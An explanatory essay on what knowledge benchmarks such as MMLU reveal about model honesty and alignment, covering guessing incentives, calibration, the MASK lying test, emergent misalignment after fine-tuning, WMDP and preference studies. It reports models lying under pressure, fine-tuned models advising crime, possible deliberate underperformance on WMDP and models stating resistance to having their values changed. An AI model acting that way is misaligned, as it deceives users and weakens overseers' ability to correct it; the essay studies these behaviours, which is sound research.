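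Q is hard to measure. Most studies compare one benchmark with another, and both may depend on ability in the same way. Looking at individual questions takes less work. Ai2 found that the 2,000 harmful prompts in WildJailbreak mostly followed the safety dimension, while the 250 harmless ones leaned towards general reasoning. Reporting the two groups separately would show whether a better score came from refusing more harmful requests or from recognising more harmless ones.

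## Honesty: guessing, confidence and admitting ignorance

Admitting ignorance is a large part of honesty, but under the usual marking scheme for knowledge tests, a model that admits ignorance scores lower than one that guesses.

### Being right, being calibrated and being honest

A model is accurate if its answers are correct, calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, and honest if it says what it believes. "Belief" here is shorthand for the answer a model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt favours another. A model can have any one of these qualities without the other two.

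- **Right only.** A model consistently names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A user remarks that she is sure it is Canberra, and the model replies that it is certainly Canberra. The answer is right, but the model has said it to agree with her and has no basis for its certainty.
- **Calibrated only.** In each of 100 difficult medical cases, a model gives its preferred diagnosis a probability of 30%, and it is right in 30 of them. It is usually wrong, and if it tells every patient that the diagnosis is certain, it also misrepresents what it believes.
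- **Honest only.** A model whose training data ended in 2021 says with complete confidence that Elizabeth II is the British monarch. It says what it believes, but it is wrong and overconfident.

MMLU scores only whether an answer is correct, so the first model would get a point for Canberra even though it is the least honest of the three.

### What number-right scoring rewards

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and has no idea about the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it will get about 10 right and 30 wrong. The table shows its average score under three marking rules if it guesses and if it abstains (declines to answer).

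| Mark for a wrong answer | Guesses on the other 40 | Abstains on the other 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (number-right scoring) | 70 | 60 |
| −1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| −1 | 40 | 60 |

Under number-right scoring, guessing can't lower the score and will almost certainly raise it. The score stays the same only if all 40 guesses are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 attempts.

A penalty of one third removes the reward for blind guessing, but it doesn't reward caution. If a model has probability p of being right and loses L points for an error, answering gains p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is positive whenever

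p > L/(1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 1/3 point for a wrong answer, guessing raises the expected score if the model is more than 25% sure. A model that has narrowed the answer down to two options should therefore guess, since it gains a third of a point on average. Abstaining is better for a model that is 50% sure only if the penalty is more than one point.

This arithmetic also matters when researchers use MMLU to check for an alignment tax. If alignment training teaches the model in the example to say "I don't know" instead of guessing, its score falls from 70 to 60 although its knowledge is unchanged. Letter scoring would avoid this misleading drop because it records an answer even when the model would say "I don't know", but it would also hide the improvement in honesty.

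The effect is smaller for a strong model, which has fewer questions to guess at. A model that can answer 88% of the questions scores about 91% if it guesses blindly at the rest, so abstaining would lower its score by only three points. That is still more than the usual gap between the leading models on MMLU.

### The argument that tests encourage models to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of marking helps explain why models still make things up. Three of the four worked at OpenAI. The paper defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, and its explanation covers both pretraining and what comes after it.

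The pretraining part compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. The researchers prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate on the left is how often the base model writes something false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. If a person's birthday is missing from the training data, a classifier judging a proposed date can do no better than a misclassification rate of about 0.5. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. The bound is then close to 1, so a calibrated base model will nearly always be wrong about such birthdays.

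A related result covers facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base model should invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. This problem doesn't affect facts that follow a regular pattern, such as spelling, or facts that many texts repeat, such as the capitals of countries.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. The second part of the argument is about why this has only partly happened. Suppose an aligned Model A signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates, while Model B is the same except that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B will score higher on any test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, because a guess has some chance of earning a point and an abstention has none. A developer who picks models by such scores will pick Model B.

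Kalai and colleagues checked how ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, are graded. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains made-up facts. The researchers conclude that adding a few hallucination tests would change little as long as most influential benchmarks reward guessing.

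### A factual test that counts errors separately

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions without answer options. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanies the paper, reports how often two models answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. The last three rows of the table follow from those figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
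| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Score per 100 questions, with 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |
| Score per 100 questions, with 3 points off per error | −56 | −201 |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers, and a user who believed it would be misled on three questions out of four. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking.

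If a test penalizes wrong answers, a model that never answers scores 0 and beats any model whose penalties outweigh its correct answers. A single score is therefore a poor summary of such a test. Reporting both the share of questions a model attempts and its accuracy on those questions is more informative, since a useless model can't do well on both.

### Objections to the guessing argument

*Incentives or Ontology?*, a reply published in December 2025, disputes the diagnosis, arguing that hallucination is a structural property of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. On this view, better marking can change how hallucination appears but can't remove its cause, and eliminating hallucination requires an added component that checks claims.

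The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Kalai and colleagues also hold that base models will inevitably make errors. They deny only that every language model must, and give the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it isn't much like a transformer, so it does little to answer the structural objection. The SimpleQA results give each side some support. The newer model made far fewer errors by abstaining more, but it was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

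Another weakness is that the proof shows only how to maximise a score, not that developers train their models to do so. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though the model's caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA, so accuracy can't be the only thing developers care about.

There is better evidence that rewards in training affect guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a model also earns a reward for saying "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Public leaderboards influence training much less directly than such rewards do, and nobody has measured how strongly.

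It is also hard to say what the penalty should be. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift, and a benchmark can't know what its answers would be used for. The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target t in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the middle penalty as 2.)

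### Telling the model how errors count

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the paper, develops this remedy. It calls a question "open rubric" if the question includes the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A question can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

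One experiment tested how marking affects the case for a simple safeguard against hallucination. Each of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The safeguard reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore have rejected it, whereas open rubrics gave developers a reason to adopt it.

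With open rubrics, the newer OpenAI model was more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from caution rather than from knowing less.

Adjusting to a stated penalty is a useful skill for a model, but most users never state one. Someone who asks an assistant about a drug interaction doesn't add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could learn to abstain whenever it sees a marking scheme and go on guessing in ordinary conversation, so evaluators need to pair open rubrics with tests that look like ordinary use.

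### Six other ways to mark a multiple-choice test

Schools and universities have long used alternatives to number-right scoring, which counts only correct answers. *Check The Scoreboard* compares six of these alternatives on 31 models, using 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects). The questions were already open-rubric, meaning that each prompt explained how answers would be marked.

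In the table, n is the number of options. The last two columns give the rank correlation between each scheme and number-right scoring. The paper reports the ARC figures, and the MMLU figures follow from the ranks it publishes.

| Scheme | How it works | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number right, reworded prompt | 1 point if right, for comparison | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/(n − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 | 0.95 |
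| Confidence-based marking | The model states low, medium or high confidence, which sets the stakes | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Elimination | The share of wrong options ruled out, or 0 if the right one goes | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Elimination with negative marking | 1/(n − 1) for each wrong option ruled out, −1 for the right one | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Point allocation | The model gives every option a probability | 0.86 | 0.90 |
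| Answer until correct | The model tries again after each error and loses credit each time | 0.86 | 0.90 |

On ARC, negative marking and confidence-based marking changed the model ranking no more than rewording the prompt did, while the other four methods changed it more. Most models score so close together on ARC that a small change can move them several places. On MMLU, all six methods changed the ranking more than rewording did, but the rankings still agreed closely.

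The result for point allocation depends heavily on one model. GLM-4.6 got 87.5% on MMLU with ordinary marking but only 0.461 with point allocation, and dropped from 13th to 30th. Without GLM-4.6, the correlation rises from 0.90 to about 0.96. Llama 3.1 70B got 75% with ordinary marking and almost exactly zero with point allocation, which is hard to explain except by unreadable replies. Point allocation may therefore change the ranking partly because some models can't follow its format.

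Under negative marking with a mild penalty, a model can also lower its score by abstaining too often. Cohere's Command R+, which abstained more than any other model, scored 0.751 on MMLU with ordinary marking. With the same answers and a third of a mark deducted for each wrong one, it would have scored 0.668. It actually scored 0.618, probably because it abstained on many questions where its chance of being right was above 25%, the point above which answering raises the expected score. GPT models rarely abstained, but this is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because rarely abstaining is close to the best strategy under this rule.

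Confidence-based marking requires more judgment from a model, which must rate its confidence in each answer as low, medium or high. Low confidence earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Medium confidence earns 2 or loses 2, and high confidence earns 3 or loses 6. A model does best by choosing low confidence when its chance of being right is below 67%, medium when it is between 67% and 80%, and high when it is above 80%.

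#### Why answer-until-correct matched users' votes

The researchers also compared each ranking with users' votes on LLM Arena, called Chatbot Arena in earlier studies. The ranking from answer-until-correct scoring agreed best with the votes. In a follow-up on ARC with GPT and open models, its correlation with the votes was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for number-right scoring. They attribute this to users liking models that respond well to correction, which answer-until-correct requires. In support, they found a higher correlation, 0.89, when a model reviewed its own first answer once.

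The follow-up seems to have covered 22 models, which gives a correlation of 0.79 an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.91. Comparing the schemes on the same models makes the difference between them somewhat more reliable than this interval implies, but it could still be due to chance. The main result is stronger because the same scheme did best on all three sets of questions.

Another, simpler explanation may be that the score also measures partial knowledge, which should help in conversation too. On a four-option question, the scheme gives 1 point if the model's first answer is right, 2/3 if its second is, then 1/3 and 0. A model that has narrowed the answer down to two options therefore earns at least 2/3 of a point.

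The scheme that best predicts users' votes gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Blind guessing earns an average of half a point per question, so the model in the earlier example, which knows 60 answers out of 100, would score about 80 by guessing the rest. Agreement with users' votes is therefore a poor reason to think that a test rewards honesty. The scheme also requires models to read more text. On SuperGPQA, the median amount per question was 29 times as large as with ordinary marking.

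### Calibration before and after alignment training

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs to know how likely its answer is to be right. In their first MMLU experiments in 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, a base model, was poorly calibrated. Without solved examples in the prompt, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points in some subjects.

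GPT-4's base version did far better. OpenAI's technical report on the model compares its calibration before and after preference training on part of MMLU, using the probabilities of the letters A to D as its confidence. A common summary of such a comparison is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

To measure calibration error, the tester groups a model's answers by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the percentage the model got right. If the model averages 90% confidence in one group and gets 80% of that group right, the gap is 10 points. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each group. GPT-4's error was 0.007 before preference training and 0.074 after it. Its average score on human exams hardly changed, so preference training damaged its calibration much more than its accuracy.

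Reinforcement learning could cause this without changing what the model knows. With a penalty β for drifting from the original model π₀, the best policy gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward. Suppose the original model gives B a probability of 60% and C 40%, and B's reward is one point higher. With β = 0.5, training raises B's probability to about 92%. The model still prefers B and has learned nothing new about the question, but its confidence is now much higher.

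Lower calibration of this kind isn't always a fault. A base model with no information about someone's birthday is calibrated if it spreads its probability over all the dates, but any date it then gives is almost certainly wrong. An honest assistant would say "I don't know" every time. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a well-aligned model to be poorly calibrated in this statistical sense. They suggest a more practical standard, behavioural calibration, which a model meets if it answers when its chance of being right is above a stated threshold and otherwise abstains.

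### Why two measures of calibration disagree

Comparing calibration across models is harder than comparing one model before and after training. Ren and colleagues measured calibration on MMLU in two ways. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The same contrast appeared among base models (98.6% and 2.5%) and in image recognition (98.5% and 15.2%).

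The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and what turned out to be true. For the answer a model chooses, it splits into two parts:

E[(a − c)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

Here c is the model's confidence and a is its accuracy on answers given with that confidence. The first part is zero if the model is perfectly calibrated, and its square root is the RMS calibration error. The second part, called refinement, shrinks as accuracy approaches 100% and does not measure whether the confidence is right.

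Consider three invented models that each report the same confidence on every question.

| Accuracy | Stated confidence | RMS calibration error | Refinement | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 95% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

Only the last model is miscalibrated, and it has the best Brier score. A developer could therefore present a more accurate model's better Brier score as progress on honesty. The Brier score is still useful for comparing calibration methods on a single model, where accuracy stays much the same.

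RMS calibration error also doesn't show whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The 60% model in the table is perfectly calibrated, but it is equally confident about everything, so a user can't use its confidence to decide which answers to doubt. A low error is most useful when the model's confidence also varies from question to question.

By this measure, alignment training again made calibration worse. Ren and colleagues found that RMS calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, though they don't say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The newest models they tested date from early 2024.

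### Confidence in models from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence mostly concerns the confidence models express in words. Users see this confidence, and it may not match the model's internal probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026), a paper on encouraging models to abstain when unsure, cites earlier work showing that preference training can amplify overconfident language. One likely reason is that people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that sounds more confident.

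The stated confidence and abstention rates of the 31 models in *Check The Scoreboard*, which include GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, varied somewhat with difficulty. Most models stated high confidence and rarely abstained on ARC and MMLU. On the harder SuperGPQA, they abstained more often and stated low or medium confidence more often.

Some models were probably still overconfident. The six that gave the fewest low-confidence answers on SuperGPQA were all GPT models, and at least two of them got less than 40% of its questions right. Low confidence was the better choice for any answer with less than a 67% chance of being right. Many models also contradicted themselves between marking schemes, for example by choosing an option under ordinary marking and then ruling it out under elimination. Within a family, larger models and those that reason before answering contradicted themselves less.

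The paper doesn't compare base models with their aligned versions, so it can't show whether alignment training still damages calibration as it did in GPT-4. This may now depend on the developer, since training can reward either confident answers or well-judged abstentions.

### Telling lies apart from errors

A model that is accurate and well calibrated can still say things it doesn't believe. TruthfulQA can't detect this because it compares a model's answers with the facts. Its multiple-choice scores also largely follow general ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests honesty more directly by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise.

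Each item needs at least two kinds of prompt. One gives the model a reason to lie, such as acting as the spokesperson of a company in trouble. The others ask about the same fact neutrally, and if the model's replies are consistent, the researchers treat them as its belief. A statement that contradicts the belief counts as a lie, while an evasive reply does not. The researchers score accuracy separately by comparing the belief with the truth.

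Suppose a model is given a company's records, which show that a product failed a safety test. When asked neutrally, the model says the product failed. When acting as the company's spokesperson, it tells a journalist the product passed, which is a lie. If the model had misread the records and believed the product had passed, the same statement would be an error. A test that only checked the statement against the records would treat both cases alike.

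In one study, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Many leading models that did well on tests of truthfulness lied readily when the prompt gave them a reason to. This fits the finding that more capable chat models tend to be more sycophantic.

In an invented example with 100 questions, a small model believes the right answer to 60 and contradicts its belief under pressure on 10. A large model believes the right answer to 90 and contradicts its belief under pressure on 30. MMLU would show the improvement from 60 to 90 but not that the number of lies had tripled.

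MASK's main assumption is that a neutral question reveals what a model believes. This is reasonable for simple facts, but a model trained to give a false answer in every context would pass as honest. Role-play is also a difficult case, because a user who asks a model to play a spokesperson may not expect the truth, but a journalist who reads the resulting statement would still be misled.

A model lies when it contradicts its own belief, so a small model may lie less often than a large one simply because it has consistent beliefs on fewer questions. The comparison is fairer if it counts only the questions on which each model has a consistent belief.

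## Knowing what is right and acting on it

Suppose two assistants, A and B, give the same answer to every MMLU question, including those on ethics and law. A user then asks each to write an email telling elderly people that their bank accounts have been frozen and that they must move their savings to a "safe" account. A refuses, and B writes the email.

The two models behave differently even though they have the same overall MMLU score, have the same score in each subject and missed the same questions. The score therefore does not determine conduct, and a finer analysis of their answers could not have predicted the difference.

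Knowledge is still relevant to conduct. A needed to know how such frauds work to recognise the request as fraudulent, and B needed the same knowledge to write a convincing email. The example also does not show that such pairs are common. Models that know more could still behave better on average, and testing this requires evidence from real models.

### What Moral Scenarios asks

MMLU's ethics questions might seem closest to measuring conduct. Most of them are in the subject Moral Scenarios, which tests whether a model can predict widespread moral intuitions. Hendrycks and colleagues took its material from ETHICS, their earlier dataset of everyday situations. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios*, a record of many models' answers, lists 895 questions. That is 6.4% of MMLU's test set, so a model that improved from 25% to 85% on this subject alone would gain almost four points overall.

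Each question describes two unrelated acts and asks whether each is clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards as of 2020. In an example from *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), the narrator drives very fast on a racetrack in the first scenario and in the suburbs in the second. The correct answer is "Not wrong, Wrong", and the other options are "Wrong, Wrong", "Wrong, Not wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong".

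A model scores the point only if both judgements are right. If it judges each act correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it will get a fraction p² of the questions right.

| Single judgements right | Questions right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 49% |
| 80% | 64% |
| 90% | 81% |

A score of 49% therefore understates the model's moral judgement. The answer options add another difficulty, because "Wrong, Not wrong" has no meaning without the two acts it refers to. The model has to judge both acts, put the judgements in the right order and find the matching letter. A model that struggles to match answers to letters, as the middle-sized Chinchilla did, could fail even if it judged every act correctly.

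An informal experiment in 2023 separated the two judgements by turning each question into two yes-or-no questions, one for each scenario. Accuracy was 37% higher on the yes-or-no questions. Part of that rise comes from guessing, since random answers are right 50% of the time on yes-or-no questions but only 25% of the time on the originals. A second, more informative version kept both scenarios together but asked for a short statement about each instead of a letter. GPT-3.5 Turbo then did as well as it had on single scenarios, and Vicuna-13B recovered 63% of its lost accuracy. For these two models, at least, the answer options caused more of the difficulty than the moral content did.

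The format also affected which model looked best. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the highest scorer on the original questions did slightly worse on single scenarios than the lowest scorer.

Prompting results support the same conclusion. *Skin-in-the-Game* (2024) describes a method that helps a model reason about each scenario separately, and reports accuracy gains of 16% to 70% on Moral Scenarios. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy, and it made GPT-4 less accurate. A prompt cannot teach a model moral norms it has never learned, so the models must have known more than their original scores suggested.

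The near-chance scores of early models were therefore weak evidence of moral ignorance. A high score is better evidence of knowledge, but only of narrow knowledge. The questions include only acts on which at least four out of five people agreed, so they leave out the hard cases. Answering them also requires only knowing what other people would call wrong. Someone who acts immorally can know this too, and a con artist may need to understand ordinary morality better than most people do.

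### Conduct can change while knowledge scores hold

Some fine-tuned models closely resemble the pair in the thought experiment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

OpenAI researchers soon produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who needs money quickly and asks for ten ideas. GPT-4o suggested freelance work, but after training on incorrect car advice it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. In a model trained on insecure code, further training on 200 harmless examples was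 enough to suppress the effect, so the first round of training probably had not erased much knowledge.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) checked this directly with MMLU. The researchers trained four models on insecure code and separate copies on secure code as a control. GPT-4o then graded each model's answers to eight open-ended questions from 0 to 100, where higher means better aligned.

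| Model | Alignment before | After secure code | After insecure code | MMLU after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | No detectable loss |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | About 2.3 points lower, not significant |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | About 2.3 points lower, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | Higher |

GPT-4.1's alignment score fell 51 points, with no detectable drop on MMLU. For Qwen3, about a third of the fall in alignment also occurred after fine-tuning on secure code, so fine-tuning itself seems to have caused part of the fall.

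The MMLU comparison used only 228 questions, four per subject, and asked each one ten times. A loss of 2.3 points is about five questions. If a model lost 15 correct answers and gained 10, its net loss would be 2.2 points, and the standard error would also be 2.2 points. The sample is therefore large enough to rule out a collapse in knowledge, but not a loss of two or three points. Using all 14,079 test questions would make the sampling error about eight times smaller.

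A model's knowledge can also decline without a matching change in its behavior. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on answers written in a malicious character, and other copies on merely incorrect advice. The incorrect advice lowered MMLU scores across subjects but produced almost no misalignment, while the malicious answers produced strong misalignment with almost no change in MMLU scores.

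That last result seems to conflict with OpenAI's, in which bad advice was enough to misalign GPT-4o. Su and colleagues used much smaller models, which may explain the difference. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters.

#### Models that state what they do not believe

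Training on wrong answers can misalign smaller models too, especially if the answers are very wrong. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) sorted incorrect answers into five levels, from small slips to nonsense, and trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on each level. When the training used mathematics problems, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. MMLU scores fell slightly after some of the training on trivia, but the drops were not related to how wrong the answers were.

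These models gave wrong answers when they responded to new questions of the same kind in their own words, but still gave the true answer a higher probability when they had options to choose from. A test scored on letter probabilities would therefore count knowledge that users would not get from the models' written answers.

In a separate experiment, the researchers taught the model one false fact at a time. They used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to estimate how strongly it still believed the true version. The more strongly it did, the more misaligned it became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The same false fact usually caused less misalignment when the training text described a coherent world in which it was true. They saw no clear loss of knowledge here either. One possible explanation is that training a model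 to assert what it doesn't believe makes it more dishonest in general, but the evidence is correlational and comes from 12 facts.

#### How general the effect is

A broader comparison suggests that lost ability explains only part of the change in conduct. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and dangerous advice. For each behaviour, they computed

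Δ = (r′ − r)/(1 − r)

where r is how often the original model shows the behaviour and r′ is how often the fine-tuned one does. If deception rises from 50% to 70%, Δ is 0.4, because the model has moved 40% of the way to deceiving every time.

The measure of ability was the average change in score over ARC, a mathematics test and a test of following instructions. It did not include MMLU. Six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original ability. One of these, Llama 3.3 70B, had the second-highest average misalignment (Δ), at 0.31. Ministral 3 14B had the highest, at 0.57, but it also lost 6.7 points of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Gemma 3 4B lost almost as much ability, but its Δ was only 0.22. The rank correlation between lost ability and misalignment across the eight models, calculated from the published figures, is only 0.26.

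Domingues and colleagues treat the weakening of refusals by fine-tuning as a separate problem.

Emergent misalignment does not occur in every model, and it can be avoided. In the comparison of eight models, Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, perhaps because the training method adjusted only some parts of its network. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect usually appeared late in training. Stopping training earlier avoided it and kept, on average, 93% of what the model had learned about the task.

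Measured misalignment rates also depend on how replies are scored. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, scored the same replies under different judges and cut-off rules and got misalignment rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a model on harmless but odd data, such as unpopular aesthetic preferences, and judged 5.9% of its coherent replies misaligned. A rate of a few per cent may therefore be weak evidence of misalignment. GPT-4.1's fall from 93 to 42 is much harder to explain this way, since the same judge graded every version and the secure-code copy's score did not fall.

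Testing truthfulness instead of academic knowledge would identify some of these models. Openly misaligned versions of GPT-4o scored lower on TruthfulQA, at 47.4%. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Its TruthfulQA score did not drop meaningfully, and only 0.1% of its answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When the prompt resembled the original coding data, misaligned answers were rare but still more frequent than in a model not trained on insecure code.

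### When knowledge is the hazard

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test like MMLU, but its makers count a low score as safe. Its questions cover biology, chemistry and computer security.

This reversal makes sense because a model cannot pass on knowledge it lacks. If model B in the thought experiment had no knowledge of dangerous viruses, its willingness to help with that subject would matter much less. WMDP therefore estimates how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed. It does not measure whether the model would refuse, so a well-behaved model with a high score may still be safe in ordinary use.

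A low score can be misleading in three ways. A weak model scores low because it has little knowledge of any subject, which is why WMDP results follow general ability so closely. A model that refuses to answer also scores low if the tester counts refusals as wrong, even though it still has the knowledge. And a model could choose wrong answers on purpose. Guessing among four options gives a score near 25%. A score of 10% on 1,000 such questions would be about 11 standard errors below chance, so the model would almost certainly be recognising the right answers and avoiding them.

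The safest result on WMDP is a score close to chance from a model that answers every question and still does well on MMLU. This combination is hard to achieve because MMLU also covers virology and computer security. Developers who remove dangerous knowledge may also remove some of what a doctor or a security engineer needs.

### Preferences plotted against MMLU

MMLU has also served as a measure of general ability in research on what models appear to want. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, one of MMLU's makers, and colleagues had models choose between pairs of outcomes and tested whether the choices fitted a consistent scale of value, known as a utility function. In their model, the probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

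P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is the average value of an outcome to the model, σ is how much that value varies, and Φ converts the result to a probability. If x is worth one unit more than y on average and σ is 1 for both, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. No set of μ values can fit a model that firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Models with higher MMLU scores had more coherent preferences and were less accepting of future changes to those preferences. If that holds up, models could become harder to correct as their MMLU scores rise, the opposite of what someone using MMLU as a proxy for alignment would hope.

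The method makes a model choose between two outcomes without letting it answer that it has no preference, so a very slight leaning can look like a settled value. Coherence may also rise with MMLU scores simply because more capable models misread fewer questions. Suppose two models have the same ranking of three outcomes. If one chooses at random, it will produce a cycle 25% of the time. If the other makes an independent error in 10% of its choices, it will do so only 9% of the time. The second model looks more coherent, although its preferences are no stronger.

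The choices are also hypothetical. Saying it would dislike having its values changed does not mean a model has resisted any change, just as recognising fraud in an exam does not mean it has refused to commit it. Gupta and colleagues warn more generally that model outputs in this kind of research often follow cues in the prompt and incentives from training instead of stable convictions. MMLU is also only a marker of ability here. Larger models differ in their training as well as their knowledge, so the trend does not show that learning more facts makes a model resist correction.

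### The case that knowledge is necessary

The best argument for giving knowledge tests to aligned models is that a model needs knowledge to act well on good intentions. A model that does not know that two drugs interact cannot warn a patient who takes both, and one that does not know what counts as fraud may unwittingly help someone commit it. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument for law, which they say a model must understand to follow rules and regulations.

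How much harm a model avoids depends on both its knowledge and its conduct. If it recognises a share k of dangerous situations, acts well in a share w of those, and never avoids harm by luck, it avoids k × w of the possible harm.

| Model | Recognises danger (k) | Acts on it (w) | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful but ignorant | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Careful and knowledgeable | 95% | 100% | 95% |
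| Knowledgeable but careless | 95% | 40% | 38% |

The model that has little knowledge but always acts on it can improve its score only by learning more. Perfect knowledge would add just two points for the model that often fails to act on what it has learned, while always acting on that knowledge could add 57.

A model does not always need knowledge to behave safely. One that refused every medical question would give no dangerous medical advice, however little it knew, but it would also be useless to patients. Models can also follow safety rules without understanding the reasons behind them. Scale Labs reports that on MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, models met over 80% of the criteria for avoiding harmful outcomes but fewer than half of those for weighing the moral considerations involved. Rules can be enough in familiar cases, so the argument that knowledge is necessary is strongest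 for a model that has to be both helpful and safe in situations its rules do not cover.

The reasoning behind the argument is stronger than the direct evidence for it. A good test would remove medical or legal knowledge from a well-behaved model and measure how much more harm its advice did. Su and colleagues' experiment with incorrect advice comes closest, since it lowered knowledge scores without making the models malicious. But their measure of misalignment deliberately excluded replies that were merely wrong, so it could not detect harm caused by a lack of knowledge. Domingues and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that a wrong answer they count as bad behaviour may only reflect lost knowledge.

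Even if the argument is right, MMLU tests only part of the knowledge the argument requires, because MMLU questions supply the relevant facts. A real patient might ask for a headache remedy without mentioning that they take a blood thinner, and the model would have to ask about other medicines without being prompted.

A low score in medicine is a good reason not to rely on an assistant for medical advice, unless the test format caused the low score. An assistant that scores well avoids this objection, but its behaviour with patients still needs a separate test.
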